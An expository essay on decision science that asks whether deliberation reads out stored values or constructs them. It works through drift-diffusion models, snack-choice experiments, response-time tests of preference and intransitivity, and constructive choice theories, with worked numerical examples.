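# Does deliberation construct preferences or read out stored values?

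## How accumulation models explain a choice, and the two readings of "value"

Evidence accumulation models, which psychologists also call sequential sampling models, describe mathematically how a person or an animal chooses between options when the information about them is noisy. In these models, each new piece of information is added to a running total, and the decision comes when the total reaches a threshold. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 introduced an efficient procedure for deciding between two hypotheses from noisy data. Psychologists later applied Wald's procedure to human choices and response times, and the models now describe decisions about perception and memory as well as preference.

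When someone judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, everyone agrees that the evidence is about the dots' motion, but researchers disagree about what the evidence is when she chooses between a chocolate bar and an orange. Some think she is taking imperfect readings of how much she already values each snack. Others think she works out the values while she decides, and that they may be different the next time. Researchers could build accumulation models without settling this question, which is a large part of why it is still open.

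### The snack experiment

Much of the evidence comes from one simple experiment. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) reports a version run in New York with 30 young adults. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the data and describes the procedure in full. Each person saw 60 snacks one at a time, stated how much they would pay for each on a scale from $0 to $3, and then had a chance to revise their prices. These prices are the stated values. Next, lying in a brain scanner, each person made 210 choices between pairs of the same snacks, with up to three seconds for each choice. At the end, they got to eat the snack they had picked in one randomly drawn choice, which gave them a reason to pick what they actually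 wanted.

In tasks like this, people choose the higher-valued snack more reliably, and faster, when the gap in stated value is large. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010), people rated 70 foods from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices. Each extra point of difference between the ratings of the two foods offered shortened response time by about 211 milliseconds.

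The choices also often conflict with the ratings. In the experiment of Krajbich and colleagues, participants picked the higher-rated food only 78% of the time. In the New York data the figure was 64%, so more than a third of the choices went against prices the same people had named beforehand. These percentages are not comparable across studies because they depend on how many near-ties the experimenters included. A theory of these choices therefore has to explain both why close calls are slow and why people often choose the item they valued less.

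### The drift-diffusion model, step by step

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) is the simplest accumulation model for two options, and it explains both facts with one mechanism. Call the options A and B and their values V_A and V_B. A running total starts at zero. At every instant it moves a little, partly in a consistent direction and partly at random. The consistent part is the drift rate, the average speed and direction of the total, and researchers usually set it in proportion to the difference in value:

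v = k(V_A − V_B)

Here k measures how strongly a given difference in value pushes the total. The random part has mean zero, and its size per unit of time is σ, the noise. The person chooses option A if the total reaches the threshold +B first, and option B if it reaches the threshold −B first.

Two formulas follow. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, set them out for judgments about moving dots, with the strength of the motion in the place of the value gap. In the notation above, they are:

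P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vB/σ²))

mean decision time = (B/v) · tanh(vB/σ²)

The first formula is a logistic curve, an S-shape that passes through one half when the two values are equal. (Machine-learning engineers use the same curve to model how people compare two outputs of a system.) In the second, tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When the process stops, the total is +B with probability P(A) and −B otherwise, so its average final position is B(2P(A) − 1). Dividing this distance by the average speed, v, gives the formula for the mean time, because 2P(A) − 1 equals tanh(vB/σ²).

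For an example with numbers made up for convenience, suppose k = 0.5, B = 1 and σ = 1, with value in dollars and time in seconds.

| Value gap | Drift rate v | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.00 s |
| $1.00 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 s |
| $3.00 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 s |

With a gap of 20 cents, the drift is small compared with the noise, so the choice is close to a coin flip and takes about as long as any choice can. With a gap of three dollars, the total moves almost straight to the threshold for the higher-valued item. Measured response times are longer than the times in the last column because people also need a few tenths of a second to see the pictures and press a button. Modellers add this as a constant called the non-decision time.

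The thresholds control the trade-off between speed and reliability. Doubling B to 2 in the one-dollar case raises the probability of choosing the better snack from 0.73 to 0.88, but more than triples the mean time, to about 3.05 seconds. Multiplying v, B and σ by the same number changes none of these predictions, so researchers have to fix one of the three by convention, normally σ.

The model is more than a flexible curve because the same few parameters determine both choices and response times. Palmer and colleagues show that, whatever the sensitivity and the thresholds, a comparison that people get right 75% of the time should have a mean response time 91% of the way from the fastest to the slowest. A researcher who fits the choices has little freedom left to fit the times, so a model could easily fail this test.

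The simplest version of the model predicts that choices that agree with the stated values take as long on average as choices that contradict them. In snack choices, the contradictory ones are usually slower. Zylberberg and colleagues account for this by letting the thresholds move closer together during the decision. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had eight students make 750 food choices in each of two sessions, one hurried and one not, and compared four versions of the model. The best version included, among other features, a drift rate that varies from trial to trial around k(V_A − V_B). Once the drift rate could vary, closing thresholds no longer improved the fit.

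In the unhurried session, a gap of one rating point gave an average drift of 0.123 units per second, but the standard deviation of the drift from trial to trial was 0.129. Taken at face value, these averages imply that on roughly one such trial in six, the evidence overall favored the food the student had rated lower. The averages are rough, since the standard deviation ranged from 0.012 in one student to 0.286 in another. Still, something about the comparison was changing between trials, and the equation does not identify what.

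### Why the noise needs explaining

The noise is easy to explain in the decisions that made the model famous. In the random-dot task, an observer watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random. The experimenter controls the share that moves together. A brief glimpse may suggest the wrong direction, so a longer look helps.

Adding up glimpses helps because the consistent part of the total grows faster than the random part. After t seconds the consistent part is vt, while the random part is typically only σ√t, so watching four times as long doubles the ratio of signal to noise. This depends on each glimpse's error being unrelated to the others. Zylberberg and colleagues stress that averaging cannot remove an error that all the samples share.

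Bakkour and colleagues also gave the same 30 people a dot task, in which they judged whether a flickering cloud of dots was more blue or more yellow. The DDM described choices and response times about equally well in both tasks. This doesn't show that people decide between snacks the same way they judge dots, because the flickering dots keep providing new information, while a picture of a snack provides none after the first instant.

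In two experiments, whatever people were accumulating as they chose between foods did not come from the display. Milosavljevic and colleagues showed students pictures of two foods for only 20 milliseconds. Without time pressure, the students took 574 milliseconds on average to choose, and they were slower when their ratings of the two foods were close, taking 616 milliseconds when the ratings differed by one point and 517 when they differed by four. *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions* reports an experiment in which people saw the names of the foods instead of pictures and still chose more slowly when the values were close.

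Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, go further and ask why a person choosing between two snacks would need to accumulate evidence at all. If she can easily tell the snacks apart and each has a value attached to it, she could look up the two values and pick the larger. Even with moving dots, they note, people integrate evidence for more than a tenth of a second only when the judgment is difficult, and recognising a snack such as an orange is easy.

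The noise has three plausible sources. It could come from retrieval, if the person has a stored value for the orange but gets a slightly wrong answer each time they consult it, much as an old bathroom scale shows a different weight at each weighing. Accumulating these answers would then give a better estimate of the value, as repeated weighing does for the weight.

The samples may instead differ because they are samples of different things. Someone considering an orange might recall the taste of the last one, then think about sugar, then about the nuisance of peeling it. Shadlen and Shohamy propose that the samples come from memory in roughly this way. Milosavljevic and colleagues also suggest that people extract features of the food one by one, retrieve a learnt value for each and add up the values.

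Alternatively, the value itself may change over time. Zylberberg and colleagues use the word "mindset" for the hunger, goals and priorities that affect how much a person wants something. For example, a very hungry person cares about the nutritional content of a snack. Someone who sees French fries may notice a craving for salt, and then judge the next few snacks by how salty they are. On this account, some of what looks like noise comes from the person wanting different things at different times.

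### Readout and construction

These candidates fall under two views. According to the readout view, values exist before the choice and do not change during it, and deliberation averages noisy readings of them. Noisy access fits this view most naturally. According to the construction view, people assemble values during deliberation from memories, attributes and goals. Varying samples and moving values both fit this view, although varying samples are also compatible with readout.

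The difference affects how we describe an ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a woman prices crisps at $2.00 and pretzels at $1.50, then chooses the pretzels ten minutes later. With the numbers used above, the DDM gives this choice a probability of 38%, so it is unsurprising. If readout is right, she made a mistake by her own standards, because she still valued the crisps more and an unlucky run of samples carried the total to the wrong threshold. If construction is right, she may not have made a mistake, because her earlier prices were out of date and the pretzels were worth more to her when she thought about the two snacks together.

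Evidence is stationary if its average stays the same throughout a decision and from one occasion to the next, however noisy each sample is. The experimenter keeps the evidence from moving dots stationary within a trial, but for snacks stationarity is an assumption. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, point out that standard accumulation models rely on stationary inputs, and connect this with the idea that people retrieve and compare values without constructing anything along the way.

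The readout view is closely connected to stationary evidence but does not require it. Krajbich and colleagues tracked people's eyes and fitted a DDM in which the drift depends on where the person is looking. The value of the food the person is not looking at gets only about 30% of its full weight. The average evidence therefore shifts within a decision whenever the eyes move, even though the ratings that feed the model never change. Drift can vary in this way when stored values are read with a changing bias, so varying drift alone is not evidence for construction.

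### Why a good fit does not settle the matter

The DDM fits snack choices well when drift rates are computed from ratings that people gave beforehand, and supporters of readout sometimes cite this as evidence. The fit counts against any theory on which people compare two known numbers in a single step, since such a theory gives no reason to expect slower choices when the values are closer. But it provides very little evidence about where the values come from.

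The values enter the model as inputs. An experimenter collects V_A and V_B in the rating phase, puts them into v = k(V_A − V_B), and estimates k, B and perhaps a few other quantities from the choices and times. The estimation is the same whether the person retrieved stored values or constructed them on the spot. If the ratings are poor measures of what people want during the choices, the estimate of k comes out lower, and the model still produces a smooth curve of about the right shape. The estimate of k therefore reflects both how sharply people discriminate between values and how well the ratings captured those values.

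Suppose Ana has a stored value for every snack and values the chocolate bar at one dollar more than the orange, but her readings of these values are noisy. Ben has no stored values. At each instant his attention lands at random on taste, where the chocolate is $3 ahead, or on health, where it is $1 behind, with equal probability. His samples average a one-dollar advantage for the chocolate, the same as Ana's. If his attention switches fast and his samples have the same total variability as hers, the two running totals are statistically the same process. With the numbers used earlier, both choose the chocolate 73% of the time and take 0.92 seconds on average. No amount of data on this one choice would distinguish them, because the model uses only the average and spread of the samples, which are the same for both.

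Fits to real data show the same thing. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted the New York data with an ordinary DDM and with a model in which the momentary value of each snack wanders around its stated price. In the second model, successive samples resemble one another, and the value resumes where it left off when the snack next appears. Both models reproduce how choices and response times depend on the gap in stated value. They present the wandering model only as a proof of principle, but it is enough to show that the familiar curves are compatible with values that move. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018), reviewing models of perceptual decisions in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, also warn that models with fundamentally different mechanisms can make very similar predictions about behaviour.

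The varying drift rate that Milosavljevic and colleagues needed also fits both readings. Defenders of readout can attribute its standard deviation of 0.129 to people consulting their stored values with more bias on some trials than on others, while defenders of construction can attribute it to values that differed between trials.

Ben's case also shows that construction becomes a distinct empirical claim when a person combines attributes in changing proportions. As described, he builds every value from scratch, but always from the same two attributes in the same proportions. His evidence is stationary, and nothing he does on this pair would count against stored values. He could be described as having a stored value spread over two attributes, and it is not obvious what would be wrong with this description.

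Lee and Pezzulo give an example of how values might change during deliberation. A chocolate bar and an orange both get high ratings, mostly for taste. Taste doesn't distinguish them when they appear side by side, so the person thinks about health and picks the orange. Health stays in mind afterwards, and the person now rates the orange higher. Suppose something like this happens to Ben, and health goes from taking up half of his attention to three quarters. The chocolate's average advantage for him falls from one dollar to zero, and he now chooses it half the time. Ana, whose stored values have not changed, still chooses it 73% of the time. An experimenter who offers the two snacks once cannot tell Ana and Ben apart, but one who offers them again later in the session might be able to.

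## The case that deliberation reads out stored values

On the readout view, someone who prices crisps above pretzels and then takes the pretzels still wants the crisps more. Economists have reason to hope this is true, because they use people's choices to predict what those people will do in new situations and to judge which policies leave them better off. Both uses assume that something stable lies behind the choices. Yet people sometimes choose differently when an experimenter offers them the same options twice, even a few minutes apart. Economists usually account for this with a random utility model. In the common version, each option has a fixed utility (the economist's word for value), chance adds or subtracts a random amount on each occasion, and the person takes the option with the higher total.

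In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed a version of this view, the discovered preference hypothesis. On his account people have consistent preferences, but when a task is new to them they don't yet know what those preferences imply. Practice, real incentives and feedback help them find out. Their first choices in an unfamiliar laboratory task may therefore be impulsive and inconsistent, but later ones should become more consistent.

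The hypothesis that people discover their preferences through practice protects the readout view from a lot of contrary data, perhaps too much. If a student contradicts herself in her first ten choices, a defender can reply that she hasn't discovered her preferences yet. If she still contradicts herself after a hundred, the defender can say she needs more practice. The hypothesis is testable only if someone specifies in advance how much practice is enough. Even then, growing consistency would be weak evidence for stored values, because a person who makes up an answer and remembers it also becomes consistent.

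### Fixed values and moving eyes

The accumulation models of Milosavljevic and colleagues and of Krajbich and colleagues define what stays fixed more exactly, as the ratings people gave beforehand.

In the gaze-dependent model of Krajbich and colleagues, the drift rate is k(V_A − θV_B) while the person looks at option A and k(θV_A − V_B) while she looks at option B, where θ, about 0.3, is the reduced weight on the value of the food she is not looking at. She values the crisps at $2.00 and the pretzels at $1.50. While she looks at the crisps, the evidence favors them at a rate of k(2.00 − 0.45) = 1.55k. While she looks at the pretzels, it favors them at a rate of k(1.50 − 0.60) = 0.90k. If she divides her time equally, the average evidence favors the crisps. If she spends more than about 63% of the time looking at the pretzels, it favors the pretzels, although she values them less.

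A person with unchanging values can make systematic as well as random errors, and researchers can use eye-tracking to test whether gaze explains them. This explanation only works if gaze affects the choice. If people simply look longer at the food they are already leaning towards, the link between looking and choosing is weak evidence of how they chose.

It also brings the two views closer together than their slogans suggest. Ben, who builds his values from taste and health, gets different evidence as his thoughts move between those attributes, just as the woman in this example gets different evidence as her eyes move between the snacks. Her case counts as readout because her stored value for the crisps is the same $2.00 each time she looks back at them.

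### Learning a utility that does not change

Spending the most time on near-ties is odd for someone who knows her own values, because the least is at stake in those choices.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, explain deliberation by supposing that the chooser has a fixed utility for each option but doesn't know what it is. She learns about it from a stream of noisy signals. Sampling these signals lowers her total utility at a constant rate, and she stops when further sampling is no longer worth that loss.

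The ordinary drift-diffusion model is the best policy for someone who knows exactly how far apart two options are in utility but not which one is better. Her thresholds should stay constant because she learns nothing about the size of the gap from the time she has already spent. This is an odd assumption to make about someone choosing between a chocolate bar and an orange. Fudenberg and colleagues instead give her a prior belief about the utilities themselves, so she learns the size of the gap as well as its direction.

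A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the chocolate's utility exceeds the orange's by exactly 1. She starts with a bell-shaped belief about the gap, centred on zero with a variance of 1, and her signals have noise σ = 1. After t seconds with a running total of X, Bayes' rule makes her best estimate of the gap

X / (t + 1)

Signals with a mean of 1 per second add up to t on average after t seconds, so if she keeps sampling, her estimate averages t/(t + 1). That is zero at the start, 0.5 after one second and 0.75 after three. The utility gap is 1 throughout, and only her estimate of it changes. But because she begins indifferent and ends up wanting the chocolate, it looks from outside, and perhaps to her as well, as if she is forming a new preference. The feeling of making up one's mind is therefore poor evidence against the readout view, and so is any brain signal for value that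 grows during a decision.

The same formula explains why long deliberation signals a small difference. A total of 1 implies a gap of 0.5 after one second but only 0.1 after nine seconds. If she has sampled for a long time and the total is still near zero, she should conclude that the options are about equally good and pick one. Her thresholds should therefore narrow as time passes, and Fudenberg and colleagues show that they eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t.

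Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when the thresholds close, the more common choice becomes less common among slower decisions, a pattern experimenters can observe. The effect depends on the person choosing when to stop. If an experimenter interrupts her at a moment unrelated to her running total, more time makes her more accurate because she has more evidence.

Fudenberg and colleagues compared the learning model with the food choices that Krajbich and colleagues had collected. On average, people decided faster when they picked the food more commonly chosen in that kind of pair. The learning model reproduces this difference in simulations, but constant thresholds alone cannot produce it. Each person had faced each pair only once, so Fudenberg and colleagues had to group pairs by the foods' ratings to estimate how often people chose each food.

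This fit is weaker support for learning than it looks. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any pattern of thresholds is optimal if the cost of time varies in the right way, so the support depends heavily on assuming a constant cost. The trial-to-trial variation in drift that Milosavljevic and colleagues needed could also explain the slow errors, since it makes errors slow without any learning about the size of the gap.

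*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates discovery with a choice between QR codes. Each code has 441 squares and pays one euro per black square. The person choosing always prefers more money to less. With no time, she can only pick whichever code catches her eye. With a few seconds, she can inspect a handful of squares and guess. With unlimited time, she counts them all and always picks the best code.

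For two options a and b, their model gives the probability of choosing a after t seconds as

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b)]))

Here u is the fixed utility, λ(t) is a noise term that falls over time, and α is an initial bias. Suppose the utility of a is 1 higher than that of b, the initial bias favors b by 1, and λ(t) = 1/t. The person then picks a 27% of the time at the start, 50% of the time after one second and 88% after three. She goes from usually choosing b to usually choosing a as she deliberates, though u stays the same. So finding that people choose differently under time pressure does not show that deliberation creates their preferences.

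Discovery is easy to accept with the QR codes because there is a fact to discover, the number of black squares. The two views disagree about whether there is a similar fact about how much someone wants an orange. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues come close to this difficulty when they ask what the relevant state of the world would be for a person at a vending machine, though they ask in order to explain why an outside analyst may not know the state. A defender of construction would say that for some purchases there is no such state until the person has thought about it.

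### What response times reveal about fixed utilities

If people have fixed utilities, it should be possible to recover them from noisy choices. The natural method is to offer the same pair many times and conclude that the person prefers whatever she picks more often, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose the momentary difference between tea and coffee is +1 in tea's favor on 60% of occasions and −2 on the other 40%. She picks tea more often, but the average difference, 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, favors coffee. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that the noise is symmetric, but they cannot verify this assumption from choices alone.

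Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise in people's choices. They assume that each option has a fixed utility u, and that a person choosing between x and y acts on a momentary difference v, whose mean is u(x) − u(y). The noise around this mean can have any shape, as long as its range has no gaps, and the shape can vary from pair to pair. The person picks x if v is positive and y if v is negative. The response time depends only on the size of v and is shorter when that size is larger, but the exact relationship can be unknown.

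Write p(x) for the share of occasions on which she picks x, and F_x(t) for the fraction of those choices that take at most t seconds. The theorem is that the data reveal a preference for x over y, meaning that u(x) ≥ u(y) in every model of this kind that fits them, if

p(x) · F_x(t) ≥ p(y) · F_y(t) for every t

The left side is the probability that she picks x within t seconds, and the right side is the same probability for y. For every time limit, x must be at least as common as y among the choices made within it. If x is strictly more common for at least one time limit, the preference is strict.

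In this made-up example, Carla and Dev each choose between tea and coffee 100 times. Each number is a count of choices made within the time limit.

| Time limit | Carla: tea | Carla: coffee | Dev: tea | Dev: coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 28 | 35 | 32 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Carla and Dev both pick tea 60% of the time. Carla's choices meet the condition at each of these limits, so if they also meet it in between, she prefers tea. Dev's choices don't meet it, because most of his fastest ones are for coffee. Fast choices come from large differences in value, so Dev may like coffee a lot when he wants it, and he could prefer either drink on average.

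The proof relies on the link between speed and size. She picks x within t seconds exactly when v is at least some level w, and she picks y within t seconds exactly when v is at most −w. The level is the same in both cases because only the size of v affects the time. The condition therefore amounts to P(v ≥ w) ≥ P(v ≤ −w) for every positive w. The mean of any random quantity is the area under the first of these curves minus the area under the second:

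E(v) = ∫ P(v ≥ w) dw − ∫ P(v ≤ −w) dw, with both integrals from 0 to ∞

If the first curve is never below the second, the mean cannot be negative, and the mean is u(x) − u(y).

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also give a realistic case in which symmetry fails. A person chooses between a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 and a sure payment of 1. Her utility for an amount m is m^α, where α measures her appetite for risk and varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, so an analyst who assumes symmetric noise concludes that she prefers it. But the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05. The response-time condition avoids this mistake because it supports no conclusion about her preference. The sure payment's utility advantage never exceeds 0.83, while the lottery's can reach 2.31, so her fastest choices, about a fifth of the total, are all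 for the lottery.

The condition is conservative, but an analyst who already accepts a standard model loses nothing by using it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always holds for the truly preferred option if the noise is symmetric or if the choices come from a drift-diffusion model with constant or closing thresholds.

With symmetric noise, response times can even rank two options, x and y, that a person has never compared with each other but has compared with a third option, z. Suppose she picks z over x with probability p, which is above one half. Because the noise is symmetric, the noisy value difference v exceeds twice its mean as often as it falls below zero, which is with probability 1 − p. A fraction (1 − p)/p of her choices of z over x are therefore faster than the response time that corresponds to twice the mean difference. If p is 0.8, that response time is the 25th percentile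 for those choices. A longer time at this percentile means a smaller gap between z and x. If that gap is smaller than the gap between z and y, she prefers x to y.

In a revised version from 2020, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied these tools to an experimental data set and reported what they called "a remarkable prediction accuracy". In an earlier study, *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, people chose between some money now and a different sum in a given number of days. The researchers estimated how steeply each person discounted the future, once from the choices and once from only how long the choices took. The two estimates were nearly identical.

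Results like these suggest that one quantity governs both what people choose and how long they take, but they don't show that the quantity existed before the experiment. The choices and response times came from the same occasions, so a discount rate formed during the experiment would produce the same agreement between them.

The theorem has a similar limitation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that the noise may represent fluctuating tastes as well as errors of perception. If it represents fluctuating tastes, u(x) − u(y) is the average of a changing preference, and the condition recovers the sign of that average. Ben's running total follows the same process as Ana's, so with enough data the method would rank chocolate higher for both. The method can find a fixed ranking if there is one, but it would also return an average ranking for many people who have none.

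*Time is Knowledge* (2024) notes that it also matters that the link between speed and strength of preference is the same for both options. If someone recognizes the chocolate bar's wrapper faster than she recognizes the orange, she will choose the chocolate more quickly for reasons unrelated to wanting it, and an analyst may infer a preference she doesn't have.

### Preferences that go in a circle

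If a person's utilities are fixed, and her utility for A is higher than for B and her utility for B is higher than for C, then she prefers A to C. Economists call this property transitivity. People do violate it in experiments, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and researchers have argued for decades about whether these cycles reflect real preferences or only noise.

Choice frequencies alone can't settle whether deliberation constructs preferences or reads out stored values. Someone's tastes could vary so that she ranks three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often. Her preferences would be consistent at every moment, yet over many choices she would pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each.

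Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, extended the response-time theorem to settle such cases. They replaced u(x) − u(y) with a strength of preference that can be any number for each pair, which allows circular preferences, and the same condition still reveals the sign of that strength. If the condition reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C and strictly for C over A, no fixed utilities can explain the data, whatever the noise. Switching between several consistent rankings can't explain them either, because the average of several utility scales is itself a utility scale.

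Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing data sets on gambles that each paid one amount with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices, 48 for each of 20 pairs. In the other, 30 people chose between five gambles in a brain scanner and faced each of the ten pairs 20 times. One participant in the second experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, but chose the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 60%. The response times met the condition for all three pairs. Another participant's choices formed a similar circle, but the condition failed for one pair, and the researchers counted the case as inconclusive.

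The method revealed a preference in 57% of cases on average in the first data set and 77% in the second. When it revealed every preference in a possible circle, the median participant's preferences were genuinely circular about 20% of the time in the first data set and 9% in the second. People often accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance several times in a row, but when they chose between the first and last gambles, they took the much larger prize despite its much lower probability.

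Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence of intransitive preferences. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the theorem applies to true choice frequencies, and researchers have only estimates. If a pair is offered 20 times, 60% is 12 choices, and a person with no preference would pick a given option at least 12 times in about a quarter of such experiments. Circles in individual participants therefore prove little, and the case depends on how often they occur across people.

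If the result holds, it counts against the simplest version of readout, in which the brain stores one number per option and compares the numbers. It is less clear that the result supports construction, because a person could apply the same rule to every pair of gambles, for example by giving extra weight to whichever difference is more striking, and the rule could produce circular preferences that stay stable for years. Gambles are also an unfavorable case for stored values. Most people have eaten many oranges, but few have any experience of a 38% chance of $425, so they have to work out its value from the two numbers.

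### Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

Some defenders of stored values look for them in the brain. The best-known evidence comes from Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, who recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets, while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. Some of the neurons fired in proportion to the value of one particular juice on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that this response did not depend on which other juice was offered with it.

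This is what one would expect if the readout view were correct. If the monkey worked out how good apple juice was by comparing it with the alternative, a neuron signalling the juice's value should respond differently when the alternative changed. A signal that stays the same across menus also provides a natural basis for transitive choices, since comparisons between fixed quantities can't go in a circle.

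In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not represent economic value at all, at least by default. Researchers don't observe value directly, so they infer it from an animal's choices and then look for neurons whose firing correlates with it. But that firing may reflect something else that correlates with value, such as how much attention an option attracts. Hayden and Niv also point out that an animal can learn what to do in each situation without ever computing value on a common scale, much as a commuter can take the right exit every day without comparing it with the others.

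Their objection is about whether these neurons represent value. Even if the neurons do, firing that doesn't depend on the menu wouldn't show whether the monkey retrieves the value or computes it afresh. A monkey that computed a new value on every trial, always combining taste, amount and thirst in the same way, would show the same firing whatever the other juice was. The recordings are good evidence against construction in which the other options help determine the value, but much weaker evidence against construction from memory or current goals.

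### What the readout view predicts

Repeated choices can test this view. Suppose Ana's stored values give her a 73% chance of picking the chocolate over the orange. If she picks the orange the first time, her chance of picking the chocolate the next time is still 73%, because her error came from an unlucky run of samples that doesn't affect the later choice. Her two choices should match about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If people repeat their deviations from their own values more often than independent noise would cause, something is carrying over from one choice to the next.

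In practice, experimenters know only Ana's stated values, which complicates the test. If she overstated the chocolate's value by mistake, she will seem to undervalue it in every later choice, and her deviations from her stated values will be correlated even though her stored values never changed. But this mistake affects all her choices equally, so their order should not matter. A choice two minutes earlier should predict the present one no better than a choice forty minutes earlier, and later choices should predict it as well as earlier ones.

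The learning versions of the view relax this a little. If people remember what they learn about their own utilities, as Plott's hypothesis suggests, their choices should become more consistent over a session, and their later choices should be a better guide to their utilities than their earlier ones. This kind of learning moves everyone towards values they had from the beginning, so it gives no reason for preferences to drift away from those values and back.

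If deliberation reads out stored values, every way of measuring preferences should also give the same ranking, apart from noise and any bias the procedure introduces. A person who prices crisps above pretzels should choose the crisps over the pretzels, rate them higher and still prefer them when a third snack is available. Researchers can test this by comparing choices with valuations. A defender of stored values can attribute some mismatches to gaze, haste or inexperience, but each explanation leads to further predictions. For example, a mismatch caused by gaze should shrink when people look at both options for the same amount of time, and one caused by inexperience should shrink with practice.

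## The case that deliberation constructs values

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would often choose one gamble over another and then name a higher price for the gamble they had turned down. Most of these disagreements went in the same direction, which would not happen if they came from noisy readings of stored values.

Weber and Johnson write in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that psychologists at first called such preferences "labile", meaning that they change easily with the way someone asks about them. By the early 1990s several researchers, including Slovic and the team of John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, had gone further and suggested that people often have no preference until a question forces them to make one.

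In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic explained that theories of rational choice assume a person's ranking of two options does not depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. If it does, no single list of utilities can reproduce her choices. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) concluded that measuring a preference is more like architecture than archaeology, because whoever asks the question helps to build the value. They proposed guidelines for asking well, which they called a building code.

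Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, argued that because people can process only so much information, they often have no well-defined preference for a product until they need one. They then construct it using whichever of several strategies suits the task.

Suppose a woman scores a chocolate bar 8 out of 10 for taste and 2 for health, and an orange 6 for taste and 9 for health. If she is in a hurry, she might compare only taste, which matters most to her, and pick the chocolate. If she adds the scores without weighting them, the orange wins 15 to 10. With more time, she might weight each attribute by its importance, and her choice would then depend on the weights.

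| Weight on taste | Weight on health | Chocolate | Orange | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.6 | Chocolate, by 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 | Orange, by 1.6 |

Her opinions of the snacks' taste and healthiness are the same in both rows. If w is the weight on taste, the chocolate's lead is 2w − 7(1 − w) = 9w − 7, which is positive only when w is above about 0.78.

Switching strategies can explain why people choose differently when the task changes, but not why the same person, in the same task, takes the chocolate now and the orange ten minutes later. To explain that, psychologists have proposed several accounts of construction as a noisy process that unfolds over time.

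### Attention that moves between attributes

Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published decision field theory in 1993. They developed it for choices between gambles, where a person's attention moves between the events that could decide the payoff. In later versions, attention moves between the attributes of the options.

At each moment the woman thinks about one attribute and registers how the two snacks compare on it. When she thinks about taste, the chocolate gains 2 points. When she thinks about health, it loses 7. Her running total P for the chocolate follows the rule

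P(t + 1) = s · P(t) + x(t + 1)

where x is the latest sample, +2 or −7, and s sets how much the earlier samples still count. If s is 1 she forgets nothing, and if it is lower the earlier samples fade. With s at 1, the sequence taste, taste, health, taste takes her total to 2, 4, −3 and −1. She decides when the total reaches a threshold in either direction, or, if she faces a deadline, picks whichever snack is ahead when time runs out.

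If she thinks about taste 80% of the time, her samples average 0.2, which is the chocolate's lead in the first row of the table. The weights in the table are therefore shares of her attention. Single samples are far from this average. Four in five slightly favor the chocolate, and the fifth counts against it three and a half times as strongly. The noise comes from her wandering attention, not from misreading anything.

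With the earlier drift-diffusion settings and, for simplicity, the same noise level, she picks the chocolate 55% of the time when taste gets 80% of her attention and 17% of the time when it gets 60%. The theory does little to explain why attention would be split one way or the other, and much of the dispute between readout and construction depends on whether the split changes.

### Scores that come from comparisons

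Decision field theory also doesn't explain where the scores come from. If the woman has simply stored the 8 for taste, she is still reading out stored values, but for a snack's attributes rather than for the snack itself.

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown (2006) proposed a theory called decision by sampling, in which people have no inner scale for taste or money. They can only judge whether one thing is better than another and count how often it wins. To value an option on an attribute, they compare it with a sample of items, some from memory and some from the situation in front of them. Its value on that attribute is the share of those items that it beats.

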